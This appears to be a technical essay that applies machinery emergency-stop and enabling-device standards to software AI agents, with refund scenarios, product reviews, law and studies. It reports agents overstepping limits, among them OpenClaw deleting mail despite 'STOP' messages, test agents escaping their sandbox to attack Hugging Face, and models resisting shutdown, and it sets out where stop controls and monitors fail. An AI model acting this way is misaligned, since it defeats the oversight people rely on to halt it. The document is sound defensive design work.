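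Even a prompt human decision would have been slow at this speed. The EU rules allow five seconds for an alert, and Knight's router would have made over 7,000 trades in that time. The rules therefore also require an automatic limit on how many times an algorithm may repeat itself. Reaching the limit disables the system until a designated employee re-enables it. If the limit had been 1,000 trades for the whole router, Knight would have reached it in less than a second.

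### The ARC-2 proposal

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) uses the three stop categories in a proposed framework for overseeing autonomous AI systems, mainly robots, after deployment. The framework compares a system's behaviour with the behaviour that assessors certified and restricts its permissions if the two diverge. Its most useful idea for software agents is that withdrawing permission and stopping are separate actions. In the paper's example, a robot that loses its permission to act halfway through moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair puts the patient in danger.

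For most triggers, they propose a gradual sequence:

1. The system switches to a restricted fallback mode.
2. It reduces its speed and autonomy.
3. It brings the current task to a safe intermediate point, for instance by returning the patient to a supported position.
4. It asks a qualified person to take over.
5. If nobody does so in time, it makes a category 1 or 2 stop.

Collisions, excessive force or a sudden move into an unauthorised area may require a category 0 stop, whatever the robot is doing.

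Revoking the transfer agent's credentials between a debit and a credit has the same effect as SIGKILL. The bank could instead issue two permissions, one for starting transfers and one for completing those already open. The emergency stop would revoke the first immediately and the second a few seconds later.

The third step of the sequence has a serious weakness because the system that may be faulty has to complete the task. On Knight's router, that step would never have finished. Eide and Holt mention an established alternative, in which a simple and provably safe controller takes over from the complex one, but treat it as complementary to their framework. For an agent with a suspected fault, an independent recovery program should be required.

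The category 0 rule could also cause harm in the paper's own example, where a robot collides with a bed rail while holding a patient. If the robot lost power, it could drop the patient unless its brakes held the load. The paper calls the automatic stop after the collision an emergency stop, but the machinery standards class a stop triggered by a sensor as a protective stop. A designer who counts automatic stops as emergency stops may forget to provide an emergency stop button.

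Eide and Holt, whose company develops governance tools for autonomous systems, acknowledge that they have no empirical validation. They specify no time for any step and leave open whether the withdrawal of permission needs a performance level. Without times, nobody can calculate how long the sequence takes, so ARC-2 lists decisions for the designer but does not define a stop that somebody could build and test. They recognise that an attacker could falsify the monitoring signals to force a dangerous stop. This is another reason to make sudden stops harmless, because a forged signal then causes only an interruption.

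### Categories for the transfer agent

As with a machine, the designer chooses a category for each stop function separately.

| Stop function | Example | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | The company installs a new version | 1, with a grace period based on measured transfer times |
| Protective stop | Payments reach a daily limit | 2, after the open transfers have finished |
| Emergency stop | An employee sees payments going to a fraudster | 0, followed by the recovery program |

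Category 0 is right for the emergency stop because completing the open transfers may cause the harm. If the invoices are forged, completing them sends up to €10,000 more to the fraudster, and the company may never get it back. Transfers that have been debited but not credited are easier to repair, since the recovery program can return the money to the payers. If the bank supports neither transactions nor reversals, category 1 is the better choice, with a gateway that blocks new transfers immediately and a timer of a few seconds.

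The protective stop can use category 2 because reaching a limit doesn't necessarily mean the agent is faulty. An employee checks the payments and either raises the limit or ends the program. The pause should have a time limit, perhaps an hour, after which the program ends and has to read the balances again when it is restarted.

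## Checking a software agent's emergency stop against ISO 13850

A category 0 stop ends the transfer agent's program and closes its gateway. The category doesn't determine who can trigger the stop, which subagents and scheduled jobs it reaches, or what keeps the agent from starting again. ISO 13850 covers these points for machines, and a designer can apply most of its requirements to an agent.

Nobody can certify an agent to ISO 13850, because the standard covers only machinery. Its purpose still suits agents, because ISO defines the emergency stop as a function that protects against damage to machinery and work in progress, as well as hazards to people. A standard written for agents would be better, but TechTarget finds no overarching design standard for "AI kill switches", the software industry's term for such stops.

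*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, already draws on a machinery standard, ISO 10218-1 for robots. The German original dates from July 2021, when few language models could call tools.

### The verdicts

In the following table, "carried over" means that a designer can apply the requirement as written. "New meaning" means that the requirement's purpose still holds, but the designer has to apply it to something else. "Fails" means that following the requirement as written would not achieve its purpose.

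| Requirement for a machine | Verdict | For a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| A single human action starts the stop | Carried over | One press, without a menu or a confirmation |
| The stop is available at all times | Carried over | It works while the model is busy and when the agent's computer doesn't respond |
| It overrides all other functions | Carried over | It acts outside the model, so the model's output can't cancel it |
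| It leaves other protective functions intact | Carried over | The log, the fraud checks and the recovery program keep running |
| It complements other safeguards | Carried over | Narrow permissions and payment limits come first |
| It creates no additional hazards | New meaning | A recovery program completes or reverses unfinished work |
| Nobody has to consider the effects before pressing | New meaning | The button has one preset effect, which the designer has tested |
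| Anyone nearby can press it | New meaning | Many people can stop the agent, and few can reset it |
| It holds until a person resets it | New meaning | It also holds against schedulers, restarts and replacement agents |
| The reset doesn't start the machine | New meaning | Restoring access doesn't release waiting calls |
| People can see at the device what it stops | New meaning | A live list replaces the pictogram |
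| It covers a predetermined section of the machinery | Fails | The agent can start new programs while it runs |
| It reaches at least performance level c | Fails | A PFH doesn't describe errors in software |

### A stop typed into the chat

A widely used agent failed the first three requirements in February 2026, although they look easy to meet. Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment at Meta, had connected her inbox to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that takes instructions by chat. She told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which an agent replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary to save space. Her instruction was in the older part, and the agent lost it.

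The agent then began running commands to delete old mail. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, the last "STOP OPENCLAW", but it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete them. In both accounts, the messages didn't stop the agent.

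OpenClaw already had a way to stop the agent from the chat. *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change made after the incident, replaces a test that covered only single words such as "stop", "abort" and "wait". None of Yue's messages was just one of these words, so the program probably passed them to the model as ordinary conversation.

The new version recognises "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", ignores exclamation marks and accepts stop words in several more languages, according to OpenClaw (2026). The phrase still has to be the whole message, so "stop, that's the wrong inbox" would presumably go to the model as before. The longer list helps, but a frightened person shouldn't have to remember which phrases are on it.

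Yue's phone could not stop the agent, just as an unplugged teach pendant cannot stop a robot. An agent therefore needs a stop channel separate from the chat, such as a physical button or a web page with a single control. It should send a command straight to the gateway, without involving the model. TechTarget also recommends keeping the kill switch outside the model's reasoning, and locking or limiting the agent if the stop system loses contact with it. Cableless pendants similarly stop the robot when communication is lost.

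The designer can test this channel by pressing the button while the model is producing output and the agent's computer is running at full load, then measuring the time from the press to the last call that reaches another system.

### Who may press it

Anyone near a machine may press its emergency stop, but people elsewhere can't reach it. An online stop lacks this physical limit. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights on the orders of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The agent should have checked who was giving the order. An emergency stop should also never delete files or transfer rights.

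Strict checks on who may stop an agent can be just as harmful. In a hypothetical scenario from Perez, an agent lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child without an account. The oven needs a physical stop button that works without a login.

For most agents, a sensible compromise is to let many people stop the agent but only a few reset it. For example, every employee who works with the refunds a support agent issues could have a stop button. If the designer has made sudden stops harmless, a mistaken or malicious press only interrupts the agent's work, and the log shows whose account sent it. People outside the company should have to go through someone who can verify their report before the agent is stopped, unless they are in physical danger.

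### Four subagents and 3,600 refunds

Suppose a company's support agent consists of an orchestrator that distributes customers' claims to four subagents, which pay them. Each subagent makes one refund a second and has a long queue of claims and its own access token, valid for 15 minutes. An employee notices that the claims are forged and kills the orchestrator.

The subagents carry on, because they already have their claims and their tokens. If all four tokens are new and nobody renews them, the company can make

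4 × 1 refund/s × 900 s = 3,600

further refunds. If the tokens have half their life left on average, the figure is 1,800. If the subagents can renew their tokens without the orchestrator, only the length of the queue limits the loss.

If the payment service itself rejects all four tokens within 2 s of the press, about 4 × 2 = 8 refunds get through. At €50 each, that is €400 instead of €180,000.

| What the stop does | Longest delay | Further refunds |
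|---|---|---|
| Ends the orchestrator, while the subagents can renew their tokens | Until the queue is empty | No fixed limit |
| Ends the orchestrator, and nobody renews the tokens | 15 min | Up to 3,600 |
| Prevents new tokens but leaves existing ones valid | 15 min | Up to 3,600 |
| The same, with tokens valid for 1 min | 1 min | Up to 240 |
| Blocks the tokens at the payment service | 2 s | About 8 |

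Short-lived tokens are a useful backup in case the block fails, but each subagent has to renew its token 60 times an hour.

The table leaves out the time before the employee presses the stop. If the employee needs a minute to find the right page and log in, the subagents make 240 refunds in that time, thirty times as many as they make after the press. A faster block therefore helps little unless somebody can find and operate the control at once.

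The four tokens should also share an identifier, which the recovery program's token should not have, so that one command makes the payment service block all four. If the employee instead has to select the subagents from a list and misses one, that subagent can make up to 900 more refunds.

### Products that block credentials

Several companies sell functions for cutting off an agent's access, and the refund example shows how much the details matter. Okta, whose software manages logins and permissions, documents a kill switch with three manual steps. An administrator disables the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire or the administrator separately revokes them.

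Somebody who carried out only those three steps could still see up to 3,600 refunds go out afterwards. If the steps took a minute, another 240 would go out during that minute. The company could meet the single-action requirement by putting all three steps and the revocation behind one button. It would still have to confirm that the payment service checks for revoked tokens.

Microsoft lets administrators disable an agent's identity, which likewise prevents it from receiving tokens. For tokens already in use, Microsoft's continuous access evaluation lets a service stop accepting a token before it expires. The first services to support it were Exchange, Teams and SharePoint Online. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that delays of up to 15 minutes are possible. For the refund agent, a 15-minute delay would be no better than letting the tokens expire.

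The mechanism also lets a token stay valid for up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) explains. That is reasonable as long as the revocation message arrives. If a payment service worked the same way and never received the message, the four subagents could make 4 × 28 × 3,600 = 403,200 refunds.

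MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a gateway that sits between agents and the systems they use. In its announcement of Agent Kill Switch, MuleSoft says that a kill revokes the agent's tokens and blocks its credentials, even if the agent tries to evade it. The product documentation, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describes a narrower control. An administrator applies the kill switch to each *model proxy*, a relay for requests to a language model, and the switch blocks the agent's identity there.

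A subagent that needs the model for every refund would stop, but one that works through its queue with ordinary code would keep paying refunds. The identifier also has to match character for character, so blocking the orchestrator's name doesn't block subagents that have their own names. A buyer should test the product on a complete agent before relying on the announcement.

According to MuleSoft's announcement, *How to see every AI agent in your enterprise*, an operator can also choose whether to halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole customer account, and whether to let current work finish or cut it off at once. These eight combinations are useful for routine problems, but in an emergency the operator has to weigh their effects before acting. Under ISO 13850, the designer should already have done that. The emergency button should have one preset effect, such as immediately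 blocking the agent and everything it has started. The finer controls can be on another page.

The name "kill switch" does not show what a product stops. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes one that detects triggers that repeatedly start an agent on the same record, and stops those triggers to prevent needless charges. In machinery terms this is a protective stop, but someone looking for an emergency stop could easily mistake it for one.

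OpenAI has a procedure that combines both kinds. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Stopping when in doubt is the right default, but the four subagents could make 7,200 refunds in 30 minutes, so an agent that handles money needs a much shorter limit.

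### Restarts that undo the stop

A machine's emergency stop latches mechanically. Software often restarts automatically instead, because developers want programs to recover from crashes without help. Cloudflare, which hosts other companies' programs, offers a function that stops a subagent immediately, but the subagent starts again the next time the orchestrator calls it. This works well for a subagent that has hung, but in an emergency, an orchestrator that detects a missing result may well restart the subagent within a second.

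OpenClaw better distinguishes interrupted tasks from stopped ones. Tasks interrupted by a restart can resume (*Release notes*, 2026), but an explicit stop is final (*Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*). The program therefore has to record why each task ended, because a task that crashed and one that a person stopped look the same from outside.

Even a final stop doesn't prevent new tasks from starting. A scheduler may start a new orchestrator, the software that manages the servers may replace the missing program with a fresh copy, or a colleague who doesn't know about the emergency may start another. ISO 13850 requires that no start command have any effect on the stopped operations, so the refund agent's latch belongs on the permission to make refunds. The company can store the state "stopped" outside the agent and have the payment service check it before every refund. If the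 service can't read the state, it should refuse the refund.

Resetting MuleSoft's product meets the requirement for a deliberate act, because an operator has to open the agent's record and confirm that access should return. The system also logs who did so. The problem is that MuleSoft also promises that the agent returns to the exact state it was in before the stop, and that correcting a false alarm takes seconds.

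Suppose the four subagents keep running after their access is blocked and retry each refused refund every few seconds. The refunds will resume as soon as the operator restores access, just as a conveyor starts on reset if its switch was left on. The subagents' queues also still hold the forged claims. The operator should end the subagents' programs before the reset, check the queues and then start new subagents with a separate command. The agent must not have credentials that would let it perform the reset.

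### What the stop has to reach

ISO describes the span of control as a predetermined section of the machinery, but an agent can start subagents whenever a task seems to need them.

By default, OpenClaw lets each session have up to five active subagents, which can start their own, down to five levels. In principle, one session could therefore have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents below it. Typing /stop in the main chat cancels the active ones and reports how many it stopped and how many it failed to stop, which a physical stop button cannot do. However, OpenClaw has another stop command, for use by other programs, whose ordinary form leaves the subagents running. Commands that an agent has deliberately started in the background can also keep running after a stop.

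Perez lists six places where somebody could halt an agent: the model, the connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, those servers' processors and the power supply. The company that uses the agent typically controls only the connections to tools and sometimes the program's server, because much of the rest belongs to other companies.

A service that the agent affects can also stop it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez recounts that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI's staff could not have used an emergency stop in time, because they did not yet know that the attack came from their agents. A payment service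 should also be able to block an unfamiliar program that behaves suspiciously, without waiting for the program's owner to act.

An agent that can extend itself freely therefore cannot meet the requirement for a predetermined span. To meet it, the designer should start with what the stop can reach and prevent the agent from creating anything beyond that, whereas a machine's designer starts with the equipment and makes the stop cover it.

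The gateway would start a subagent, schedule a job or rent a server only after recording the item and a way to cancel it. A person at the stop control could then see a current list of everything it stops. Some outside services offer no way to cancel a request, so the agent should need a person's approval before using one for anything that could do serious harm.

This restriction makes the agent less useful, since it can't use services that nobody has connected to the gateway. It is probably excessive for an agent that only reads public web pages, but worth accepting for one that can spend money or delete records, because it makes the emergency stop work.

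### Why a failure rate doesn't carry over

PFH covers only random hardware failures, whereas software errors are systematic, so the same input in the same state produces the same failure in every copy. OpenClaw's list of stop words is an example. Judging by the old test, every computer running that version always recognised "stop" but never recognised "STOP OPENCLAW", so how often the stop failed depended on what people typed.

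Duplicating the software doesn't help either, because identical programs receiving the same input fail together in practically every case (a common-cause failure). The second channel has to work differently. For example, the payment service can block the tokens while the operating system kills the program.

Testing can show how often a stop fails under test conditions. After 3,000 successful stops in a row, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail, provided that real emergencies resemble the tests. Yue had tried her agent on a small test inbox, where it worked well. Thousands more trials there would not have revealed the problem, because the inbox was too small to trigger compaction.

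Learned behaviour makes this worse. A programmer can check a list of stop words for gaps, but nobody can inspect a language model and find every condition in which it will ignore an instruction. When the supplier installs a new model, earlier test results may no longer apply.

A designer can still calculate a PFH for the physical parts of the stop, such as a button and a relay. For the rest, the methods that ISO 13849-1 uses against programming errors are a better guide. The code that blocks the calls should be short, contain no learned components and be reviewed by someone who didn't write it. Testers should then inject faults, for instance by disconnecting the gateway or filling the agent's memory, and repeat the tests after every update. These measures can justify confidence in the stop, but they don't yield a performance level for the whole function. A supplier who advertises one should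 have to explain how they derived it.

The failure calculation also assumes that a machine has no model of its stop button. An AI agent may have one, and Perez surveys experiments in which some models act to prevent their own shutdown. Such failures would occur precisely when somebody was trying to stop the agent, so an average over ordinary operation would be misleading. Perez concludes that the stop must depend on controls that the agent can't alter, disable or circumvent. The block at the payment service meets this condition as long as none of the agent's credentials can change the service's settings.

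### How often anybody stops a harmful system

A well-designed stop doesn't help if nobody uses it or has the authority to. To find out what happens in practice, Perez took 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and had two language models from different companies classify each one independently. He set the classification rules in advance, resolved the models' disagreements by a fixed procedure and decided the hard cases himself. After he excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

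In 972 of them, or 80%, nobody and nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| An infrastructure provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 |

Perez judged that in 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one had been available but unused. A stop would have been possible in the other 632, but the legal or institutional authority to use existing means was missing in 506 and the technology was missing in 126.

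For agents the proportions are reversed. In 30 of 35 incidents where an autonomous system lacked a stop that would have been possible, the technical means to stop it were missing. This supports putting effort into designing the stop itself, but only six of the 30 incidents involved software agents. Most of the others involved vehicles and robots.

The 80% figure isn't the failure rate for attempts to stop an AI system, because the database collects harms and so tends to miss cases in which somebody pressed a button and nothing bad happened. The coding rules also exclude withdrawals that came after the harm was complete. The two models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five.

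The split between missing authority and missing technology is the least secure result. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content on platforms as gaps in the law, although he also noted that nobody can reliably filter such content in advance. A reader who gave more weight to the filtering problem would move many cases into the technical group.

### What the law requires

Of the forty laws, standards and company policies in Perez's survey, only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those apply to a system in operation: the EU's AI Act and one law each in South Korea and Vietnam.

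Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to let the people overseeing it interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, which must bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26(5), the organisation using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. Public authorities can order a system off the market, but the Act gives them no power to use the stop button.

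These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The refund agent and Yue's inbox assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

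Article 14(4)(e) is short compared with ISO 13850. It provides for a button and a safe state but doesn't mention latching, reset or the span of control. One of the Act's recitals adds that a system should have constraints it can't override itself. A supplier could still fit a button that halts the orchestrator safely, let a scheduler restart it a minute later, and argue that the product meets the article's wording.

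South Korea's law lets the head of any central government agency demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to correct, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require a suspension or recall. None of the forty instruments fully specifies when a stopped system may run again.

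In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would go further for the largest developers. It would require them to be able to stop a model from producing output, end access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined incident. Developers carrying out an order would also have to preserve the model and its operating data, which would help investigators find the cause before anyone restarted the system. The bill has not become law, and Perez notes that it doesn't specify the sequence in which developers should apply the measures.

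A company that buys an agent can write the requirements of ISO 13850 into the contract without waiting for legislation. The contract can set a maximum time from pressing the emergency stop to the agent's last outgoing call, and require the supplier to repeat a test of the stop after every update.

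## Applying the enabling device to a software agent

An emergency stop leaves the refund agent running until somebody presses the button, whereas an enabling device would let the agent pay refunds only while somebody held a switch. If that person fell asleep or walked away, the refunds would stop without anyone having to notice a problem. This makes the device attractive for systems that people rarely stop in time.

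The switch in a robot cell combines five properties, however, and the designer has to test each one separately for software.

| Property in the robot cell | Verdict | For a software agent |
|---|---|---|
| Permission lapses when the person lets go | Carried over | The gateway refuses calls as soon as the person's signal ends |
| Permission is separate from the command | Carried over | The gateway enforces it, whatever the model's output |
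| The robot moves slowly while the person holds the switch | New meaning | The gateway limits or delays irreversible actions |
| The person is close enough to see the hazard | Often fails | The harm may occur in a system that nobody is looking at |
| Letting go and clenching both stop the robot | Fails | A wrong payment triggers no reflex in the hand |

### Permission that doesn't depend on the model

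*OpenPodcar2* (2026) describes a research vehicle with a handle the operator has to hold. When the operator lets go, a relay disconnects the drive motor from the battery, whatever speed the driving software is commanding. The software plays no part in deciding whether it needs permission.

Many agents lack this separation. OpenAI trained Operator, an agent released in January 2025 that operates a web browser, to ask for confirmation before sending an email or completing a purchase. In a test of 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases that called for confirmation, and nobody had a chance to refuse in the other 8% (OpenAI, *Operator System Card*, 2025). Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, asked in 91% of cases overall but in 100% of those that involved completing a financial transaction (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

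Those are good results for a trained behavior, but an enabling device that worked for 92% of a robot's movements would be unacceptable. A gateway can block every payment until a person approves it, whether or not the model asks for permission.

### Approval prompts

The most common form of permission is a prompt for a single action. The agent proposes a command, and a person approves or rejects it. If the person doesn't answer, the agent doesn't act, which is the right default. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the programs that connect models to tools, sets the rule that such a program never answers its own approval requests. Four of the five programs it tested wait indefinitely for an answer.

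Rejecting a command does much less than releasing an enabling device, though. It blocks only that command, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that agents are designed to then look for another way to reach the goal. Releasing the switch stops the whole robot, so a software counterpart should close the gateway to all irreversible actions at once.

The larger problem is the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%)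 rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't risking their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces the prompts. People may look more carefully when their own data is at stake, but that doesn't explain why the rate fell so far within a session.

Prompts also tend to show too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed the command to run a script but not what the script would do. Switching the prompts off is like taping the enabling switch, and it takes only one click. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start with all permission checks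 bypassed.

Anthropic addresses this with an automatic check of each action, which caught 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943 (89.6%). In machinery terms, the check is a safeguard that triggers a protective stop without anyone having to hold a device. However, Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The sessions with the most suspicious commands then depend on human review, which did badly in the experiment, although people may be more careful when the prompts suddenly return.

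### Permissions that expire

A designer can also give the agent a permission that expires. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), every permission has a fixed lifetime, and an agent can't give a subagent a permission that outlasts its own. An agent that works for hours needs repeated renewals, each of which appears in the log. Such designs are still unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents with lasting memory and found that only 72 dealt with authority. Almost none had a way to let permissions expire.

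A permission's lifetime determines how much the agent can do after its supervisor leaves. At 20 actions a second, a permission valid for 60 s allows up to 1,200 more actions. A lifetime of 5 s reduces this to 100, but the supervisor has to renew the permission 720 times an hour and will soon do so without looking. Holding down a key is easier. The key sends a continuous signal, and the gateway closes when the signal ends.

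Limits other than time also make sense. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that a permission can still be valid after the task is finished, and that a call that was appropriate as the first step may not be appropriate as the fiftieth. A permission for at most 50 refunds caps the damage no matter how fast the agent works.

### Watch mode and what replaced it

OpenAI came closest to an enabling device with *watch mode*. On sites where a mistake could do more harm, such as email services, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode turned on when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. OpenAI wrote at the time that it might revisit this.

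Neither product exists any more. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* now refers users to ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's browser Atlas paused on sites such as those of financial institutions to make sure the user was watching. It was due to stop working on 9 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work*.

ChatGPT Work has a *cloud browser* that runs on a remote computer and keeps working after the user closes the laptop or turns off the phone. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists the need for information, a sign-in or a confirmation as reasons for the agent to pause, but not the user's departure. OpenAI has thus replaced the user's continuous permission with approval for each important action. The reason is probably commercial, since people delegate tasks so that they don't have to watch them.

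The cloud browser separates permission to enter a website from permission to take particular actions there, so a user who has allowed the agent onto a site still has to confirm a payment.

### A person or only a connection

Several mechanisms resemble an enabling device but don't involve a person. A *heartbeat* is a message a program sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. Deochake's proposal for heartbeat-bound credentials, cited in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026), makes subagents' credentials depend on heartbeats from the agent above them. Stock exchanges offer *cancel-on-disconnect*, which withdraws a trading firm's open orders if its connection drops.

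Both are useful when a computer or a network fails. Neither would have helped Knight Capital, whose router stayed connected and kept sending orders for the whole 45 minutes. A robot with a cableless pendant stops if it loses either the radio link, which shows that the pendant is working, or the signal from the enabling switch, which shows that something is holding the switch.

| Mechanism | What keeps the agent acting | If the person leaves | If the person stays but stops paying attention |
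|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | A click for each action | It waits at the next prompt | It continues if the person clicks out of habit |
| Renewable permission | A click at each interval | It stops when the permission expires | It continues if the person clicks out of habit |
| Watch mode | An active user on the page | It pauses | It continues |
| Heartbeat or cancel-on-disconnect | A working program or connection | It continues | It continues |
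| Held key | Constant pressure | It stops at once | It continues |

The person's signal also has to come from something the agent can't operate. An agent that controls a computer's mouse and keyboard could click an "I'm still here" button itself, so the enabling control should be on a separate device, such as a phone or a foot pedal wired to the gateway.

### A speed limit for irreversible actions

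Holding a key achieves little if the agent can do all its damage before the person lets go. Suppose the supervisor needs 2 s to see that something is wrong and release the key, which is longer than the average reaction times in the robot experiments because there is text to read. The gateway needs another 0.5 s to close. At 20 irreversible actions a second, the agent completes

20 × (2 + 0.5) = 50

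actions in the meantime. At one action every 5 s, at most one can fall within the 2.5 s.

| Rate | Actions before the stop takes effect | Time for 3,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per second | 50 | 2.5 min |
| 1 per second | At most 3 | 50 min |
| 1 every 5 s | At most 1 | 4 h 10 min |

Lowering an agent's action rate helps the supervisor in the same way that the 250 mm/s speed limit helps the technician. The gain is smaller for software, because an arm's braking distance falls with the square of its speed, while the number of actions an agent takes before it stops falls only in proportion to its rate. A lower rate also makes the work take longer. As the last column shows, the slowest agent takes 100 times as long as the fastest, and somebody has to hold the key for over four hours.

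Only irreversible actions need the limit, so the agent can read, calculate and draft at full speed. The limit has to apply to all subagents combined, since four subagents each acting once every 5 s take four actions in that time. It should also account for the size of each action, because a single command can delete 10,000 records. A gateway that counts that command as one action has the same flaw as a robot controller that checks the torch tip but not the elbow.

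### Staging actions before they take effect

An agent doesn't have to work slowly if its actions take effect after a delay. In *staging*, the agent prepares its actions at full speed, and the gateway displays each one and holds it for a fixed time before carrying it out. If the person lets go during that time, the gateway discards everything that is still waiting.

With a delay of 60 s, the agent could prepare all 3,000 refunds in 2.5 minutes, and the last would go out after 3.5 minutes instead of more than four hours. If the supervisor notices the first wrong refund and closes the gateway within 60 s, no wrong refund goes out. If this takes 90 s, 600 refunds go out in the last 30 s. Staging therefore gives people more time to notice a problem but still relies on them to do so.

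Nobody can read 20 lines a second, so the display needs a summary. A summary such as "3,000 refunds, €150,000, 2,900 of them to one account" is alarming at a glance, whereas each refund by itself looks normal. Staging adds delay, especially when each step depends on the result of the last. An agent that waits 60 s after every step can take at most 60 steps an hour.

The gateway has to check the permission again when it carries out the action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for since-fixed vulnerabilities in three agent products. In 12 cases, the approval had never covered what the agent actually did. In the other five, it remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. The paper also tests five language models on tasks in which an approval could change between preparation and execution. Without a signal that the approval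 had changed, all five models mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up its current status. The service that carries out the action is therefore a better place for the check than the model.

### What the supervisor can see

The technician stands in the cell so that she can see the torch. According to Perez, hazards are much harder to recognise in software agents than on an escalator, where everyone can see them. Two recent studies show how large this difference is.

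Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed a visible check in two. In the other two, it passed the check but contained a silent defect, such as a mistake in an unusual case. Participants were warned in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions, but they resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%).

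Beginners resolved about 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The 2 s reaction time is therefore realistic only for harm that is obvious once it appears on the screen. A supervisor needs minutes to recognise a subtle error, and a speed limit that allowed for this would make the agent too slow to be useful.

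The results also count against watch modes that pause when the user is inactive. When participants resolved a silent defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, probably because they were reading the code, compared with 43% when they missed it. Such a mode would interrupt users who are reading carefully and keep running for users who are typing but have missed the defect. Eye movements, heart rate and breathing didn't reliably separate the two cases either, so a better sensor may not solve the problem.

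*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using an agent that operates a web browser. One participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the cart contained only two. For the last study, the researchers designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy barely improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before.

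Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web pages in 14 of 16 tasks. But they sometimes avoided a trick without noticing it, and dividing their attention between the agent's written plan and the live page made them less aware of tricks.

### No reflex for the third position

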